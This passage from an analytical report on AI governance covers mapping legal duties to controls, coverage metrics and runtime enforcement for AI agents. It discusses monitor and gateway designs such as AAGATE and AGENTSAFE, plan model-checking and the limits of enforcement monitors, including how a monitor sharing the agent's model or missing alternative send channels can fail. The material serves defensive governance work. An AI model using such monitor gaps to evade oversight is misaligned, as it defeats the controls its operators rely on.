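When requirements conflict, Etemad's rule is to apply the most stringent one. The paper finds only two potential conflicts, and neither tests that rule much. Federal rules require outside peer review for high-impact systems, while Ontario emphasises internal governance, but an organisation can do both. Quebec's duties apply to every automated decision that uses personal information, while federal duties are light for low-impact systems, so an organisation subject to both can follow Quebec's rule. Few organisations are likely to be in that position, because the federal directive binds federal institutions and the Quebec law covers private companies.

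Etemad also describes harder conflicts. Testing for bias may require demographic data that privacy law restricts, and publishing how a visa system sorts applications may help people game it. Etemad recommends that a governance committee weigh the options in such cases and record its reasons. This implies that the strictest-requirement rule has limits.

The claimed savings are also uncertain. Etemad reports that separate assessments take 12 to 16 weeks per system, based on data from 15 organisations. Etemad's estimate of six to eight weeks with SCITUS comes from illustrative scenarios, not from organisations that used the framework. Etemad also works at Scitus Solutions, which shares its name with the framework.

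### One notice control for the retailer's agent

The strictest-requirement rule works best for notices. The retailer must give up to three for its customer-service agent: the EU's notice that a customer is dealing with AI, Quebec's notice that a decision is fully automated and, if the agent helps decide who may pay in instalments, Colorado's notice before use.

All three duties require someone to tell the customer what part AI plays, so they can reasonably share a control. The rights to an explanation and to human review concern some of the same decisions but require a different action, so under the intent test they belong in a separate control. Eisenberg and colleagues made the same distinction for Colorado's old act, with one control for disclosure and another for appeals.

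| Part of the notice control | Where it applies | When the customer sees it | Evidence artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that the customer is talking to an AI system | Required in the EU; the retailer uses it everywhere | Before the agent's first reply | Dated copy of the notice and a log of its display |
| A statement that the refund decision was fully automated, with a way to ask for reasons or reach an employee | Required in Quebec; optional elsewhere | In the message that announces the decision | The message, and a record of whether an employee took part |
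| A notice that automated technology helps to decide who may pay in instalments | Colorado, if the agent takes on this task | Before the customer applies | Dated copy of the web page |

The retailer can show the opening statement to everyone because none of these laws forbids telling customers more than it requires. It could also use Quebec's message everywhere, but it would need enough staff to handle the resulting requests for review.

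The control still has to keep its separate parts. The Quebec part depends on whether the agent decides a refund alone or passes it to an employee. Nobody knows this when a chat begins, so an opening statement that every decision is automated would sometimes be false. The Colorado part may need new wording, because the state's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 clarifying the law's disclosure requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

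If the retailer buys the agent, responsibility is also split. The vendor has the EU duty to build in the opening statement, while the retailer sends the refund messages. When one party holds evidence that another needs for a control, UGAF-ITS gives the first a duty to produce it and the second a duty to accept it, under a contract that binds both. The retailer's contract could require the vendor to keep the opening statement switched on and to supply the log showing that it was displayed.

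### When one law says keep and another says delete

It is harder to set one rule for records than for notices, because keeping more records can itself break the law. For example, the retailer's recruitment agent rejects one applicant in Denver and another in Lyon. Colorado's three-year retention rule covers a record of each decision, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Colorado SB 26-189*, which summarises law firms' analyses. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping the agent's logs, but the GDPR allows the retailer to keep personal data only as long as it needs them. The retailer might conclude that it needs a rejected applicant's data for 12 months, in case of a legal claim.

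If the retailer keeps all applicants' data for the same period of *t* months, Colorado requires *t* ≥ 36 and the EU rules require 6 ≤ *t* ≤ 12. Neither range contains the other, so neither requirement is the stricter one in Butt and colleagues' sense. Their fallback is to demand both, but no single period can satisfy both because the ranges don't overlap. Keeping data for three years would hold the Lyon applicant's data two years too long, while keeping it for one year would destroy the Denver applicant's record two years too early.

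The retailer can comply with both laws if it stops using a single retention period. Each record needs a field for its jurisdiction and a deletion date based on that field. The control can still have one owner and one procedure ("keep each record for the period that applies, then delete it"), but its settings have to vary by jurisdiction.

A compliance check that covers only one law can easily miss conflicts with another. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), an automated tool for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, compares a company's stated retention period with the Act's six-month minimum, so a policy of keeping every log for ten years would pass. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) is better because it treats retention and deletion policies as one requirement and cites the GDPR alongside ISO standards.

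*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) describes a 2022 case in which Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for storing too much information about erasure requests in its logs. The paper recommends keeping deleted data out of logs, recording only what is essential and setting an expiry date for old logs. These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the common advice to log everything an agent does.

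Varying the settings does not help if both laws protect the same person, as they might if someone living in Lyon applied for a job in Denver. The GDPR lets a company refuse an erasure request when EU or member-state law requires it to keep the data. The AI Act's six-month retention requirement would qualify, but Colorado's three-year requirement would not. The retailer could remove anything that identifies the applicant, but the record might then prove little to Colorado's attorney general.

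Encryption can partly solve this problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs of agents' actions, makes entries unreadable by destroying the keys that protect them. The system derives each entry's key from a master key covering a period of time, so a deleted entry key can be derived again while the master key survives. If Denver and Lyon records shared a master key, destroying it would make both unreadable, so the retailer would have to separate them beforehand or re-encrypt the ones it must keep. The paper does not claim that this method satisfies the GDPR. It says compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

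For conflicts that remain, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, propose that companies keep a conflict registry, sort AI deployments by their exposure to different jurisdictions, and apply controls in proportion. Neither the registry nor the sorting has been tested in the field, but both are cheap to adopt. Kurtz and Krawiecka rate the tension between keeping logs and the GDPR as moderate. They reserve their highest rating for cases such as China's algorithm filings, which they consider incompatible with trade-secret protection in the EU and the US. That seems overstated. Trade-secret law mostly permits, rather than requires, a company to protect its own secrets, so a filing could be commercially damaging but lawful. The conflict is more serious if the algorithm belongs to a vendor and the contract forbids disclosure.

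Each entry in the registry records the conflicting requirements, the jurisdictions involved, the nature of the conflict, how the company handles it and what risk remains. The retailer's entry for applicant records would list Colorado's three-year retention requirement and the GDPR's limit on storage, along with the rule for setting deletion dates. The remaining risk would be applicants protected by both laws, whose files a lawyer should review before anyone deletes them.

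## Comparing frameworks and judging what a mapping proves

A finished crosswalk lets a company trace each of its controls to the corresponding clauses, but it does not show whether the company chose a suitable framework or whether anyone carries out the controls. Frameworks are also hard to compare because the term covers statutes, catalogues of controls and software.

Seven criteria separate them fairly well:

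- Legal effect: is it binding, voluntary, or a basis for a certificate?
- Object: does it govern a particular AI system, the work of managing risk, or a whole organisation?
- Risk: does a list in a law settle how risky a system is, or does somebody measure it?
- Reach: which jurisdictions' rules does it cover?
- Agents: does it deal with tool calls and sequences of steps, or only with AI systems in general?
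- Executable checks: does it include rules that a computer can evaluate, or only text for people to follow?
- Validation: who has tested it, and on what?

Dhiman treats each instrument's legal effect, object, definition of risk and the kind of evidence it produces as structural facts that any mapping must respect. The criteria on agents and executable checks matter a good deal for a system that can pay refunds, but less for ordinary software.

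### Differences that a clause-by-clause table hides

Dhiman's Unified AI Governance Taxonomy compares the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 on five layers: normative purpose (what the instrument is for), governance subject (what it governs), risk logic (how it decides what is risky), control architecture (what form its demands take), and evidence and assurance (what a company can show at the end). It groups the controls into eight domains: accountability, risk assessment, data, transparency and records, human oversight, robustness and security, monitoring after release, and suppliers. Dhiman keeps the layers separate in the hope that a change in one, such as a postponed deadline, will leave the others intact.

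A chain connects each control to its origin. In Dhiman's example, the principle that people should not suffer discrimination leads to a company's fairness policy, then to a method for measuring bias, then to the duty in Article 10 of the AI Act, and finally to a documented bias evaluation. A designer can follow the chain from the principle to the evaluation, and an auditor can follow it in reverse.

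The layers are useful mainly because they show differences that an ordinary crosswalk leaves out. ISO's oversight controls concern the organisation, while Article 14 concerns a particular system. A typical table might put both in one row called "human oversight", along with part of NIST's Govern function, and a reader could easily conclude that meeting one of them meets the others. Suppose the retailer has a company-wide policy that managers may overrule any software. This might satisfy an ISO auditor, but if the recruitment agent the retailer bought can't be halted, the vendor still hasn't met Article 14.

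Dhiman worked alone from documents and illustrated the taxonomy with two invented cases instead of testing it in an organisation. These limitations hardly affect the claims about structural differences, which anyone can check against the texts. They matter more for the claim that a single register of controls reduces work, for which Dhiman offers no measurements.

### Why a legal verdict and a measured risk should stay separate

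In one of Dhiman's cases, a bank uses AI to score people for credit. Annex III lists this use, so the system is high-risk under the Act however well it performs in tests. Under the NIST framework, the bank would measure the risk in context, for instance by checking error rates, differences between groups of applicants, and changes over time, and it might find that the remaining risk is low. The bank's own assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 might fall between the two, perhaps because the bank depends heavily on one supplier. Dhiman's rule is to record all three results and never let a favourable measurement override the legal classification.

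The average of these verdicts has no clear meaning, because the legal category either applies or doesn't, while measured risk is a quantity. Suppose compliance software rates each verdict from 1 to 5, giving the legal category a 5, the measured risk a 1 and the organisational risk a 3. The average is 3, which a dashboard might label "moderate". But the Act has no duties for moderate systems of this kind. The bank either has to keep logs, arrange human oversight and meet the other high-risk requirements, or it does not. Staff who relied on the average could relax the oversight and break the law, even with excellent test results. The bank also could not use the Act's exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, because credit scoring profiles people.

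The low measurement is still useful because Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk. Good results can affect how much oversight the system needs, but they don't remove the requirement.

The legal category can also understate an agent's risk. The retailer's customer-service agent is not high-risk under the Act, but tests might show that it sends one refund in fifty to the wrong person. A company that looked only at the legal category would then do too little. Dhiman cites a substantial literature that criticises the Act's lists for misjudging risk. That may be a good reason to amend the Act, but the bank has to follow the current lists in the meantime.

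### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves open

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system. The Act's main high-risk requirements concern a particular AI system's data, logs, oversight and security, which the auditor may have examined only as examples of how the organisation works. Dhiman calls treating the certificate as evidence of compliance with the Act "a category error with liability consequences".

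Even the Act's own requirement for a management system covers more than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that includes a strategy for regulatory compliance and conformity assessment, the procedure a provider uses to establish that a system meets the Act before selling it. In webinar slides, BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared Article 17 with existing standards and found that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality standard, includes such a strategy. BSI sells standards and certification, so it gains from demand for a new standard, but readers can check its comparison against the texts.

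*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) sets out the layers needed to get from a law to a certificate: laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. For fairness, a law might require fair systems, a standard would specify what fairness demands, a procedure would set out how to test for it, a tool would run the test, and a certifier would confirm the result. A certificate can therefore cover only what the standard and the test beneath it covered. A crosswalk usually connects only the first two layers, laws and standards. But the framework puts ISO/IEC 42001 in the same layer as standards for particular technical properties, which loses Dhiman's distinction between governing an organisation and governing a system.

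Article 40 of the EU AI Act links standards to legal conformity. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write a standard at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the published standard against the Act and, if the two match, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is referenced there, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the provider meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The standard remains voluntary, but a provider that uses another method has to demonstrate that the method meets the law.

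The first such standard, EN 18286, covers providers' quality management systems and, BSI notes, follows the structure of Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. Dhiman's remark that no harmonised standard yet provides the bridge is therefore out of date for Article 17.

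For agents, the more important standards cover logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) and cybersecurity (Article 15). A presumption based on EN 18286 does not extend to those articles. In January 2026, Nannini and colleagues found that the drafts of these standards had not yet reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. Nor had the drafts on risk management, accuracy and robustness, data quality and bias. The standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

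To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts after a positive enquiry, without the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. When a draft is published this way, comments from the enquiry go into the next version, and work on that version begins immediately after publication. A company that maps its controls to a first edition will therefore probably have to revise the mapping fairly soon.

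It's also uncertain how well these standards will fit agents. The risk management draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness. But Nannini and colleagues report that The Future Society, a think tank, expects the standards to fall short on risks from agents. They also report that recent classifications of attacks on agents appeared too late for the cybersecurity draft.

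### Frameworks written with agents in mind

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework has four parts. First, organisations should assess the risks in advance and limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data. Second, they should make people accountable, with checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. Third, they should apply technical controls, such as testing and lists of permitted services. Fourth, they should inform and train the people who use the agent. Once an agent is running, the checkpoints and the limits on its access matter most. The retailer could require a person to approve refunds above €200, but it would still have to choose how to enforce that requirement.

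NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, is a programme for producing standards, so a company cannot yet comply with it as it can follow the NIST framework. The initiative places no requirements on running systems. It supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. The identity work could eventually help a payment service determine which agent sent a request and on whose authority.

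The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released its AI Controls Matrix in 2025. The matrix contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains, with mappings to the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. It applies to cloud-based AI generally, not only to agents. Its objectives on access, logging and monitoring concern systems in operation, but a company has to choose how to meet them.

Two research proposals are much more specific about what software should do. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) turns the four functions of the NIST framework into a software architecture for agents. Every web request, database operation or file operation that reaches outside the system must go through a single gateway, and network rules block any other route. A monitoring agent reviews planned actions before they are executed. Another component collects the warnings and decides whether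 to keep watching, alert somebody or quarantine the agent, and it can trigger a kill switch. A language model translates laws and company rules into policy code.

The gateway is the most convincing part of AAGATE because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. If the retailer's agent could reach the payment service only through a gateway, a check there would apply to every refund. The monitor is less convincing because, in the design, a language model does the reasoning for every agent, including the monitor, so one weakness in that model could affect both the monitor and the agent it supervises. Huang and colleagues present the architecture as a blueprint for others to test and adapt.

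*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) divides the governance of agents into nine components, from an inventory of the agent's capabilities to recovery after a failure. While the agent runs, policy code authorises or denies its tool calls, and actions in designated danger classes go to a person who can approve, change or refuse them. In one example, a hospital's agent can open only the records of patients assigned to the clinician who asked. If something goes wrong, the system can slow the agent down, pause it, cut it off from sensitive data or shut it down permanently.

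The paper also proposes measurable guarantees. A hospital might require its system to halt an unauthorised attempt to open a record within 200 milliseconds, at least 99.9% of the time. That would still let about one attempt in a thousand through. A database can return a record in less than 200 milliseconds, so a check before the query would protect the patient better than a fast halt after it. Khan and colleagues propose validating the framework with 50 to 100 test scenarios and measures such as the share of planted instructions that the controls block, but they report no results.

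### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Legal effect and reach | What it governs | How it treats risk | Agents and run-time checks | Validation or backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; EU | AI systems and companies' roles | Lists of uses and products | No separate rules for agents; logs and means of intervention | Regulators |
| NIST AI RMF | Voluntary; US, open to others | Risk management | Measured in context | No separate rules for agents; means of deactivating systems | Public guidance |
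| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable; international | The organisation | The organisation's own assessment | General controls | Outside audit |
| Unified AI Governance Taxonomy | Voluntary; covers the three above | All three objects, kept apart | Three separate verdicts | Names agents as a gap; no executable checks | Two worked examples |
| UGAF-ITS | Voluntary; covers the same three | AI in road transport | A level entered for each component | Software checks the mapping, not actions | Four invented systems |
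| Unified Control Framework | Voluntary; laws added by mapping | A company's uses of AI | 50 risk scenarios, without measurement | Three scenarios on AI agency; no ready-made checks | Mapping to one state law; interviews with colleagues |
| IMDA framework | Voluntary; Singapore | Organisations that deploy agents | Assessed before deployment | Approval checkpoints and limited access | Government guidance |
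| NIST agent initiative | None; US | The development of standards | Not defined | None yet | Work in progress |
| AI Controls Matrix | Voluntary; mapped to several standards and laws | Cloud-based AI | Through control objectives | Access, logging and monitoring objectives | Industry catalogue |
| AAGATE | None; built on the NIST framework | Running agents | Scores from security signals | Gateway, monitor and kill switch | Blueprint for testing |
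| AGENTSAFE | None; general | Agents, from design to recovery | A register for each agent | Policy code, escalation and graded containment | Test plan without results |

No framework in the table is legally binding and also includes executable checks on an agent's actions. The AI Act can lead to fines but lets the provider choose the means of intervention, while AAGATE and AGENTSAFE describe those means in detail but have no legal effect. A company will probably need at least one of each kind. The retailer might take its duties from the laws, its organisation from ISO/IEC 42001, its approval points from IMDA and its gateway from AAGATE.

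### What a coverage percentage measures

Most mappings come with a coverage figure. UGAF-ITS, for example, links 52 of 55 obligations from ISO/IEC 42001, 34 of 37 from the AI Act and 55 of 62 from the NIST framework to active controls, for an average of 91.7%.

The result depends on which obligations Butt and colleagues counted. Coverage would fall to about 76% for both frameworks if they included all of the Act's high-risk obligations (about 45) and all 72 NIST subcategories. Their exclusions are defensible, since a road operator's engineers cannot do a certifier's work, but a reader who sees only the percentage would not know that anything was excluded.

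Which obligations are missing also matters. The gaps in the AI Act column make up only 8% of it, but they concern conformity assessment, registration and marking, which a provider generally has to complete before selling a high-risk system in the EU. Missing seven NIST outcomes would not prevent a sale. Butt and colleagues themselves argue that the 8% is more informative than the 92%, which seems right. A list of the gaps, with the legal consequence of each, would help a company more than the average does.

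A team can also raise its coverage by writing another control. When Eisenberg and colleagues added their control on incident response, their coverage of Colorado's former AI act rose from 93% to 100%, although no company had yet done anything differently. Improving a catalogue this way is sensible, but the percentage has little to do with what companies do in practice. The 93% also can't be compared with the 91.7% for UGAF-ITS, because the first figure describes one state law and the second averages three instruments.

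Butt and colleagues call their figure "scoped" coverage, to keep it apart from readiness for an audit. They also tried to measure whether a deployment could produce the evidence its controls call for. Their score for "instantiation depth" is

*D* = 0.5*d* + 0.2*r* + 0.3*s*,

where *d* is the average number of AI components per tier divided by four, up to a maximum of 1, *r* is the share of components that are high-risk, and *s* is the number of owners divided by the largest number in any scenario. Two systems with the same coverage can differ in depth. The urban intersection scores 0.94 and the highway corridor 0.68.

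These scores need rechecking. The urban system has twelve high-risk components in three tiers and the maximum of three owners, so by the formula it should score 1.0. The bus corridor, with five components, two tiers and two owners, should score at least 0.51, but the paper reports 0.49. Even a corrected score would reflect only a system's size and ownership. A large system with many owners has more possible sources of evidence, but the score doesn't show whether anyone has produced that evidence.

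A company could avoid much of the confusion by reporting separately how many obligations it has mapped to controls, how many have controls in operation, and how many have controls shown to work. Suppose the retailer has 40 obligations. It might have mapped 38 of them to controls (95%), put the controls for 30 into operation (75%) and obtained evidence from the last quarter that the controls for 22 worked (55%). A report could call any of these percentages "coverage", including the first, which is the highest and the easiest to achieve.

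### Controls that nobody carries out

*The Authority Resolution Framework* makes a more basic criticism of mapping. A company can match a control to the right regulation and name the right person to carry it out, while in practice someone else decides or nobody does. A crosswalk would not show any of the problems in the paper's example, in which a consumer-goods company requires a regional director to approve discounts above 10%. The previous director has moved to another post, but sales staff still ask that person out of trust. The pricing system may still list the old director as the approver. Sales may calculate the discount from the list price and Finance from the invoice price, so they disagree about which deals exceed 10%. Staff also approve urgent deals by phone and fill in the record later.

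People can often work around such discrepancies because they know whom to ask. An agent that relies only on the pricing system's list of permissions might send a request to someone who no longer has the authority to approve it, and the log would show a completed approval.

To find the discrepancies, the paper proposes comparing a year of recorded approvals with emails and notes, analysing who contacts whom, and asking staff whom they would consult. It combines the results into a score for how far actual authority differs from documented authority. Nobody has yet tested this method, and analysing employees' correspondence would raise data-protection questions in the EU. Comparing approvals with emails and notes seems the most practical part, since an auditor could do it on a small sample.

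Eisenberg and colleagues had already replied, in effect, that a mapping identifies which controls a company needs, and that other people have to establish whether the company has carried them out. When they trace a documentation duty from the AI Act through their framework, they place the final judgement on compliance outside it. They write that using the framework alone "does not guarantee that enterprises meet their governance obligations" and call independent evaluation critical. They also accept that their controls rely on people, and that companies also need mechanisms that act directly on an AI system's behaviour.

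The reply fairly describes what a crosswalk is for. The criticism applies mostly to companies that do nothing beyond the crosswalk, and to anyone who presents a coverage figure as a measure of compliance. Adding the date of the latest evidence to every entry can reduce the problem by making it easy to find a control that nobody has used in a year. Staff can still fill in records afterwards, as in the discount example, so the company also needs to test the control. It could have an agent in a test environment request a 12% discount without approval and see whether the pricing system accepts it.

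## Deciding which controls must act while the agent runs

A company that has matched its duties to controls must then decide when each control acts. Its crosswalk might list both a refund limit and a fairness review. Software has to apply the limit before the money leaves the account, but people can do the review months later on a sample of decisions. The dispute over runtime enforcement is largely about how many duties, like the refund limit, require software to apply a control before the agent's action takes effect.

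### Why some rules need a check during the run

Kaptein and colleagues make the strongest case that some controls have to act while the agent runs. They treat each compliance rule, which they call a policy, as a function:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1.

*A* is the agent's identity, along with registered details such as its purpose and owner. *P* is the partial path, the steps the agent has completed so far. *s* is the action it proposes next. Σ is the organisational state, which holds facts that one agent's path doesn't contain, such as which data other agents have opened. The result is the probability that carrying out *s* would break the rule. The function must return the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce a verdict.

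Suppose the retailer forbids its agent to email anyone outside the company after reading the customer database in the same run. On Monday, the agent emails a courier to ask about a delivery, which the rule allows. On Tuesday, it reads the database and then proposes the same email to the same courier. The agent, the tool and the message are identical, and only *P* differs. An ordinary permission depends on the agent's identity and the type of action, but not on *P*. It therefore has to either allow both emails, which breaks the rule on Tuesday, or refuse both, which blocks a legitimate email on Monday.

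An instruction in the agent's prompt can at least mention the database, but it cannot block the email. The retailer could also use a permission system that withdraws email access as soon as the agent reads the database. That would work, but it is a form of runtime enforcement, because the system follows the run and blocks an action based on an earlier step.

Verdicts can also be graded. In one of the paper's example policies, every data source has a sensitivity level, and an outgoing message scores the highest level the agent has read so far, divided by the top of the scale. If customer complaints rate 8 out of 10, any external email after the agent has opened one scores 0.8. The program that evaluates the policies then combines their scores:

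*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

With a second policy at 0.5, *v* is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Kaptein and colleagues describe *v* as the probability of at least one violation, but this is correct only if the violations are independent. When two policies respond to the same database read, their violations are not independent, and the formula counts the read twice. They also acknowledge that current scores indicate severity and that nobody has calibrated them against real violations. The argument about Monday and Tuesday still holds because it depends only on a yes-or-no rule.

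Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing a policy engine of this kind, and their paper reports no experiments. Their commercial interest matters less here than it would if they were claiming that the product works well, because anyone can check the logic of the argument.

### Where the argument stops

The argument holds when a rule depends on the path and a company has to prevent violations without taking away a tool that the agent needs. Many legal duties don't meet these conditions. For example, Colorado's duty to keep records for three years and the EU's requirement to support staff's AI literacy don't depend on the order of an agent's steps. Among Kaptein and colleagues' eight example policies, three depend only on the agent: whether its definition has changed since registration, whether its documentation is complete, and whether it is running during permitted hours.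 Software can check these once, before the task begins.

Narrower access can also make a path-dependent rule unnecessary. The retailer could split its agent in two, giving one agent the complaints and the other the marketing email, so that no single run could handle a complaint and then send a marketing email. The agents would have to be properly separate, because if they exchanged messages, the forbidden sequence could run across both. The agent that handles a complaint could also no longer email the customer a discount. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar trade-off for coding agents, where isolating an agent's tools in a sandbox is safe but takes a lot of maintenance because staff have to configure each new capability.

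A more technical objection is that software can check some path-dependent rules before the run starts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which a language model writes its whole plan as a short program before it sees any untrusted data. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every move between points. A model checker then searches the map for a route that breaks a rule. The retailer's rule could be that no marketing email may follow an opened complaint. If the checker finds a route that breaks the rule, it returns that route as a counterexample, and the language model uses it to repair the plan before any tool runs.

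This shows that Kaptein and colleagues' claim that path-dependent rules can be enforced only at runtime is not strictly true. But the method needs a complete plan, and most of the agents they describe choose each step after seeing the result of the last. CaMeL's runtime checks also still have to enforce rules that depend on actual values, such as the size of a refund. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, which can make it reject safe plans, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the number of states becomes unmanageable for tasks of realistic size. Something also has to ensure that the agent carries out only the plan that passed the check. The argument that runtime enforcement is necessary still looks sound for an agent that decides as it goes and needs all its tools.

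### Koch's method for placing a control

Koch offers a way to decide case by case. The method begins by rewriting each requirement as a control tuple, κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩. For the retailer's rule on marketing email, the seven parts could be:

- *a*, who acts: the customer-service agent
- *x*, the type of action: sending a marketing email
- *r*, the protected resource or outside effect: the customer's inbox
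- φ, the condition: the customer's consent is on record
- δ, the decision: deny the action if the condition is not met
- ε, the evidence: a log entry that identifies the consent record
- *o*, the accountable owner: the head of marketing

Filling in φ is the most useful part of the exercise because it shows which requirements, such as "treat customers fairly," cannot be written as a condition that a program could check.

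Koch then applies six criteria. A requirement suits runtime enforcement if:

- the harm has to be prevented before the action, and not just assessed afterwards;
- a program can observe the relevant facts in advance;
- the rule is precise;
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgement;
- mistakes are hard to undo;
- the company can log the outcome and attribute it clearly.

The procurement agent from Koch's case study can search catalogues, compare quotes and draft purchase orders. Its five requirements end up in different places.

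| Requirement | Suitability for runtime enforcement | Where the control belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive purchase orders | High | Restricted vendor directory, plus a check of the vendor's ID before each order |
| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | Approval gate at run time |
| The agent uses only the systems it needs | High to medium | Limited credentials, plus authorisation of particular tools and actions |
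| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design of the ranking, periodic audit, human review of exceptions |
| Every action that changes something can be attributed and replayed | Medium to high | Logging at run time, storage and replay afterwards |

The €5,000 rule passes easily because the amount appears in the proposed order, comparing it with €5,000 takes no judgement, and the money may be hard to recover. The fairness requirement fails because "fair and contestable" is, in Koch's view, too open-ended for a fixed check before each action. Unfair treatment may also show up only across many rankings, so a program that checks one ranking at a time could lack the evidence to detect it.

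Software can still help with a requirement that scores low. The procurement team could hide the nationality of a supplier's owners from the agent, which is a design limit. It could also hold any decision to drop a supplier until an employee has reviewed it. The software would enforce the review, and the employee would judge fairness. Koch's default is to escalate ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person. The danger is that a company writes a narrow rule, such as the one on nationality, and reports that it has automated fairness. Koch proposes testing for this by asking whether the control preserves the meaning of the original objective.

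The criteria are heuristics, and Koch does not specify how to weigh them when they conflict. For example, a mistaken €15 refund breaks a precise rule but hardly justifies much engineering. No one has tested whether two teams applying the criteria to the same requirements would place the controls in the same layers.

### What a program that can only stop an agent cannot enforce

Koch's criteria draw partly on a theory that is much older than today's agents. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this must never happen". Formally, a rule *G* is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it has some step *i* after which nothing can repair the violation:

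if σ is not in *G*, then for some *i*, no continuation of the first *i* steps of σ is in *G*.

One of Schneider's examples, that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, is almost the same as Kaptein and colleagues' database rule. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and starts in the first. Reading a file moves it to "file read", where it halts the program at any attempt to send. The monitor has to store only one fact about the path, however long the run is. Schneider warns that the monitor must recognise every way of sending a message. For an agent, these could include calendar invitations and comments in shared documents as well as the email tool.

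Blocking actions does not ensure that a required action eventually happens. Schneider gives the example of a seller who must provide a service once a customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but the seller can respond by doing nothing. No finite period of inactivity proves a violation, because the seller might still provide the service. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents, using the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A gate that allows or blocks each action beforehand cannot enforce this rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never arrive, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops runs that would have complied.

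Most legal duties to act come with a deadline, so a violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot keep the deadline from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a rule against logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login. It cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow within three time units of a request, because halting the system would only make the delivery less likely.

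The retailer faces both prohibitions and duties to act. The EU's consent rule for marketing email is a prohibition, so software can hold each email until it finds a consent record. Colorado's 30-day deadline for explaining an adverse decision is a duty to act. Shutting down the recruitment agent would not meet it, because a rejected applicant would still have no explanation.

The limit applies to programs that can only stop actions. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) uses an enforcer that can also cause them. To enforce consent, it blocks any use of personal data without prior consent. To enforce erasure, it needs an interface for ordering the database to delete particular items. The retailer could likewise schedule a program to send each explanation on day 25, provided someone has written it by then.

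Another solution is to turn the duty to act into a prohibition. If software blocks each rejection until an explanation is attached, no applicant can receive a rejection without one. This is consistent with Schneider's theory, since enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but the stricter rule can stop lawful conduct. Hublet and colleagues call an enforcer transparent if it intervenes only when the rule would otherwise be broken. This enforcer would not be transparent, because Colorado allows the explanation to come after the rejection. Delaying some rejections by a few days seems a minor drawback if the deadline is never missed.

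All of this assumes that the monitor can identify what the agent is doing. A program can read a refund's amount exactly, but deciding whether an email contains personal information often requires interpretation, typically by a classifier or another language model. Ray shows that for a single decision, the information available to the gate limits how accurately any rule can separate violations from lawful actions. At that limit, catching more violations means blocking more lawful emails, and combining several checks that use the same information doesn't help. For legal requirements that depend on interpretation, runtime enforcement therefore reduces violations but cannot guarantee that there are none.

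### Human approval as an alternative

People can apply rules that no program can. An employee who reads a complaint can see that the customer was recently bereaved and that a discount offer would be tasteless, or that a refund is owed even though the order number is wrong. Human approval can replace an automated rule, but software must still decide which actions to hold and then hold them. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat approval as a step that a governance system can call for, and consider the rules about when to ask and what to show the reviewer the harder part.

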